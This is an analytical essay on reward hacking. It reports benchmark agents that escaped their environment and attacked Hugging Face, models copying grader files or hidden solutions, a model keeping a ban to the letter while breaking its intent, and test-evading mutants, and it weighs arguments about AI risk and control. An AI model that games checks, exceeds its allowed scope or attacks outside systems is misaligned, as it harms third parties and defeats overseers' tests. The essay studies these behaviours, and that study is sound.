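Much of the activity looks like trial and error. Agents probed the software around them to see what it would allow and requested access to private data. When refused, they tried other routes. Exploration without a definite aim was one of the motives in 44 of the 100 cases. Wijk and colleagues write that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. When their environments restarted unexpectedly, some agents confidently announced patterns that others soon disproved. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

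Other steps look much more like reasoning. One agent noticed traces of other agents, inferred that some might have the same task, and left them a message. A coordinating agent divided the work and gave out hundreds of assignments. An agent that planned to interfere with the scorer estimated that this was more likely to ruin its result than improve it, and dropped the plan before submitting. Another built a monitoring system to find out which of several explanations for the restarts was right. Trying things at random would be unlikely to produce these steps in so few attempts.

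The agents also often recognised that nobody intended what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found many statements to this effect in the agents' reasoning, contrary to Fortune's suggestion in July that the agents may not have thought of it as cheating. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. The investigators found only a few cases in which ethical doubts changed what an agent did.

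This evidence is limited because the investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. But they could read the agents' original reasoning in the passages they checked, so the findings are unlikely to be entirely invented.

Trial and error also played a part before the test began. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common as it went on. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden copy, submitted it as its own work and got a positive reward. Rewards like this could turn cheating into a habit without any agent planning it. The habit probably made the attack more likely, and the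 agents then used reasoning to apply it to a situation they had not met in training.

The third premise held in this case, because people had several chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Agents had used an earlier message board in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff decided they did not need to stop the test. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed one weakness and restarted its security tests on 7 July. It did not notice the suspicious activity that led it to discover the attack until 19 July, after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

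A blind search would probably not have reached Hugging Face. The benchmark gave no credit for getting out of the test environment, finding other agents or entering another company's systems, so its score could not have guided a search from one step to the next. The agents judged for themselves what counted as progress. Their judgment replaced the graded score that fuzzers and bacteria depend on, which matters more than whether it amounts to full understanding.

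Yet the agents badly misunderstood their situation. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a general way to work out the secret strings. But after reading a paper about the benchmark, they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any string they had not obtained in the intended way. Hundreds of agents attacked a company to get around this check. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and received full marks. A simple learner that submitted a string and saw its score would have discovered this at once and had no reason to go further. The agents could not learn this way because each agent's run ended when it submitted an answer.

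## What each reading implies about risk

If systems find exploits through invention, a developer who blocks the known ones should expect others. If a system finds them only by trying many actions in a badly designed task, better tasks should remove most of the danger. Some writers on AI risk think this dispute hardly matters, because strong optimisation of a wrong objective is dangerous whether or not the system is inventive.

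### Exploits that designers cannot foresee

The creativity reading leads most naturally to this argument:

1. Exploits are inventive.
2. Systems become more inventive as they become more capable.
3. Designers cannot list exploits that they cannot foresee.
4. So blocking the known exploits will not make a capable system safe.

Few people defend all four steps together. Lehman and colleagues hold the first, and they come close to the third when they write that experts fail to penalise some solutions because the experts never imagined anything so ridiculous. In one of their examples, Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to work out the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The results scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert saw chaotic piles of rock that nobody with any experience would accept. Krakovna and colleagues support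 the second step by warning that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weak one would miss. Thaman (2026) draws a milder conclusion in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* and expects diminishing returns from blocking exploits as models find subtler ones, unless test builders keep improving the tests too.

An experiment by Charles Ofria, which Lehman and colleagues also describe, shows how blocking can fail. Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with a high rate of mutation. The programs could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and he wanted to remove this advantage to see the effect of robustness alone. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. This should have kept copying rates from rising, and they did stay constant at first, but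 later they rose.

Ofria discovered that he had used the same inputs in every test. Mutants passed the test if they stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, and they then copied themselves quickly everywhere else. He changed the test inputs to vary in the same way as those outside. This helped, but programs then evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time, at random.

Suppose a mutant performs the tasks half the time, so it has a 50 percent chance of getting through the test. If no further mutation triggers another test, it takes this risk only once, while its descendants keep the advantage. Suppose also that each generation grows 1.5 times as large as it otherwise would (an invented figure). After two generations, the expected size of the mutant's line, relative to an ordinary one, is

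0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125,

and it pulls further ahead from there.

Ofria's third attempt worked. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and, as the experiment ran, deleted any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

This case supports the argument's conclusion but not its first two steps. The programs were not especially capable, their mutations were random, and the test selected the mutants that could pass it. The third fix also shows a gap in the reasoning. Ofria didn't have to list the tricks a program might use, because he measured the result he cared about where it mattered. Designers can sometimes rule out a whole class of exploits this way without foreseeing any of them.

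Some other fixes in the collection also lasted. GenProg's users eventually got proper repairs by improving their tests or forbidding certain behaviours. Sims's swimming creatures exploited errors in the simulator by rapidly twitching small body parts. After he corrected the errors, they evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. But these systems were weak by current standards, so they are limited evidence about what a capable model would find after a fix.

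### Tests, rules and customers

The search reading supports a more reassuring argument:

1. A system finds exploits only if it can make many cheap attempts at a badly built task.
2. Attempts outside a simulation are usually slow and costly.
3. Before a system makes important decisions, it has to pass tests, obey rules and satisfy customers, and people stop it if it misbehaves.
4. So exploits will do only limited damage.

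Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend the second and third steps in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Both improved through repeated practice, but AlphaZero took a few hours, while the cars took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. They also imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

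Narayanan and Kapoor discuss specification gaming only briefly and take no position on whether exploits are creative. They say that reinforcement learning on a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing it, and give the boat as an example. They predict that in the open-ended real world, agents built this way will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". They still want research on designs that are less prone to gaming. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. Their main defences are outside the model, such as limited access rights, monitoring, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold.

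A tool that the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, complicates this. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do to treat sepsis. The tool seemed accurate when Epic validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to explain why organisations are slow to adopt complex models for important decisions. It also shows that a test can share a flaw with the system it is supposed to check, and that an ineffective tool can be dangerous in a hospital.

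Tests also miss rare behaviour. A system that misbehaves once in 1,000 uses has about a 90 percent chance of passing 100 tests without a failure (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). It will then misbehave about 1,000 times in a million uses. If each failure is small, like a wrong refund, monitoring can catch the problem while the total harm is still small. Monitoring is far less useful if one failure can cause a disaster. Testing can also cause harm, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face.

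The first step is doubtful for language models, because Claude Opus 4.5 found its airline-ticket upgrade by reading the policy, and any easily repeated trials had happened earlier, in training.

### Strong optimisation, whatever does it

A different argument makes the danger independent of how a system finds its plans:

1. The objectives people write down rarely match exactly what they want.
2. The harder a goal is to reach, the more of the plans that would reach it do harm along the way.
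3. This is a fact about the plans, whatever finds them.
4. So a strong optimiser is dangerous even if it has no creativity, desires or self-awareness.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for the middle two steps in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). Bensinger imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length. We know only that the plan would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal, such as a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because plans are more likely to succeed if they include steps to gather resources and eliminate threats, almost regardless of the goal.

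A formula makes the assumptions clearer. Let g be the share of proposed plans that are harmful, h the chance that a harmful plan succeeds, and b the chance that any other plan succeeds. Then the share of successful plans that are harmful is

gh / (gh + (1 − g)b).

Suppose 1 percent of the proposed plans are harmful. If the goal is easy and harmful plans succeed no more often than others, 1 percent of the successful plans are harmful. If the goal is so hard that harmful plans succeed 1,000 times as often as others, the share rises to 91 percent. But if the system proposes one harmful plan in a million, the share is 0.1 percent even for the hard goal.

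In the discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Quintin Pope objected that training does not select networks at random and that human plans don't look like random draws either, which suggests that g could be very small. Another commenter questioned h and b, seeing no reason why lethal plans should dominate among successful plans. One defender replied that neural networks lack the biology and culture that shape human plans, so their plans will differ from ours much more than one person's differ from another's. Pope's objection is fairly strong for language models, since they learn from human text, but later training on rewards can change which plans they propose. Richard Ngo objected to the framing, saying that agents that try to achieve goals are the core of the worry and that Bensinger had called this a misconception.

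*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) illustrates the argument with a story about a very capable model that only predicts text and has no wants, memory or long-term plans. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model's answer is to buy them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The user doesn't run the program, but Veedrac suggests that if they had, copies of the model might have improved it step by step, adding error handling, a shared record of results and better coordination, until it became a powerful agent that nobody had intended to build.

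The story shows how an agent could arise from a system that isn't one, but it can't show how likely this is. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* pointed out that an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood would be a harmless number on paper. Veedrac agreed, saying that such a result is safe because it comes from a very limited domain.

### Hardening the tasks

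Thaman tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on multi-step tasks such as processing data and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts. In one task, a model had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead found the identifiers in one of the grader's files and copied them, which took two steps. The table shows the results for five of the models, in percent.

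| Model | Task success | Exploits on standard tasks | Exploits on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Thaman then hardened the tasks by restricting access to files, protecting the scoring code, checking each step and randomising intermediate outputs. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, a relative reduction of 87.7 percent, while task success hardly changed (83.2 and 82.8 percent). The most effective single measure reduced the exploit rate by only 41.5 percent. The starting rate of 6.5 percent is higher than the average of the 13 published rates (about 4.6 percent), perhaps because it includes longer chains of tasks, but the fall is too large for this difference to matter much.

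We would expect this if most exploits depend on badly built tasks. It also counts against the view that blocking is futile, because hiding the grader's files stops a model from copying answers even if the designer didn't foresee which file it would use. However, Thaman didn't train the models on the hardened tasks. Ofria's programs got past his defences because they faced the test over many generations, and a model trained repeatedly against fixed defences might do the same.

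Fixing one exploit can also leave others open. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes one task that models could exploit with fake software packages, fake processes or fake programs. It recommends searching for remaining weaknesses after every fix.

The harder versions of Thaman's tasks are relevant to the argument from strong optimisation because they required more honest work but left the same shortcuts available, which is like lowering b while h stays the same. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, as the formula predicts. But a longer task also gives a model more chances to come across a shortcut. Honest solutions typically took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. If o3 had the same chance of an exploit at every call, its rate would rise from 11.8 to about 21 percent, slightly more than the 19.6 percent Thaman observed.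 The extra length could therefore explain the whole increase for o3. It can't explain GPT-4o's increase so easily, since the same calculation gives 1.7 percent and the observed rate was 4.1 percent.

### Instructions that do not name the exploit

Developers can tell a model not to use loopholes instead of closing them. If developers can't foresee exploits, the instruction has to work without naming them. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested this on 89 programming tasks. They put a folder called "admin" where the model could find it, containing the official solution and the tests, and recorded any access to these files. They varied how much the prompt revealed. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model accessed the files.

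| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 44.9 | 47.7 |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 52.3 |
| Do not access solutions or tests | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Do not read the admin folder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 16.3 |

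For four of the models, the vaguest warning cut the rate roughly in half, and a hint about the kind of exploit cut it much further. Gemini's rate went up with the vague warning, but with fewer than 90 runs per condition, this could be chance. Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic case, because developers usually don't know which loophole a model will find. A general request to respect the intention therefore lowers the rate for most of these models, but it isn't reliable.

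Even an explicit ban can have a gap, because a model can satisfy it literally, like any other specification. GLM-5.2, which had been told not to read the folder's contents, had already run the solution and the tests. It reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but not running them.

The rates without any instruction are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that models should not explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for. In one run without an instruction, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, which is hardly an attempt to deceive. The experiment also detects only the exploits that the researchers planted, so a model that avoided the folder and cheated in some other way would count as honest. Opening the folder took no invention, so the experiment provides little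 evidence about whether instructions would prevent more inventive exploits.

### Ability and tendency

A low exploit rate can mean that a model rarely finds exploits, or that it finds them and doesn't use them. Let a be the chance that a model can find a working exploit in a task, and t the chance that it uses one it could find. The observed rate is then

e = a × t.

A rate of 1 percent could come from a model that finds an exploit in one task in a hundred and always uses it (a = 0.01, t = 1). It could also come from a model that can exploit every task but does so only 1 percent of the time (a = 1, t = 0.01). For the second model, a change in the prompt or in its training could raise the rate up to a hundredfold without making it more capable.

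Thaman's results suggest that models differ in how often they exploit tasks largely because of tendency rather than ability. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were almost equally successful at the tasks, but only o3 exploited the standard versions. Opus 4.5 could very likely copy a file that o3 could copy. Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.5 against such behaviour, and reasoning training probably raised o3's exploit rate.

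Roth and colleagues also tested four of their five models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and a program that follows the instructions can't pass, all four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks. On EvilGenie they cheated on at most 2 percent. GLM-5.2 exploited the admin folder more often than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A low rate on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to cheat or will behave well elsewhere.

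Researchers can measure ability more directly by asking models to cheat. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports a test in which three frontier models looked for exploits in 1,860 tasks without seeing the code that checked their work. They found at least one in 22 percent of the tasks, and in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the benchmark that Roth and colleagues adapted. These figures show how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often a model would cheat unprompted.

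AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats. This doesn't refute the claim that models become more inventive as they become more capable, because more capable models may also have had more training against cheating. A model that passes its tests without cheating has shown only a low tendency to cheat under those conditions, and may still be able to. Ofria's mutants, for example, passed his first test perfectly while keeping the ability to copy themselves quickly.

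### What each argument recommends

All three arguments support putting the grader where the system can't reach it, limiting what the system can access, and recording what it does. Someone who fears unforeseen exploits can value these measures because they block whole classes of exploits. Narayanan and Kapoor see them as ordinary engineering. The measures also restrict the domain in which a strong optimiser acts, which was Veedrac's reason for considering a measurement safe.

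The disagreement begins once a system has passed hardened tests without a single exploit. Narayanan and Kapoor would give it gradually more important work and keep monitoring it. Anyone persuaded by the creativity argument should first have people try to make it cheat, using loopholes that its developers did not know about. Bensinger would take little comfort from a clean record on easy tasks if the next goal were much harder, because in his view the danger comes from what it takes to reach that goal.

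The two readings also differ on whether to restrict powerful AI. If strong optimisation is dangerous no matter what system does it, there is a case for limiting who can build the strongest systems, or for not building them at all. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* rejects this approach, called nonproliferation, as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and recommends spreading defences across society instead. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that making powerful AI widely available would help society withstand misuse by people but, if the pessimists are right, could also release a system that nobody can control.
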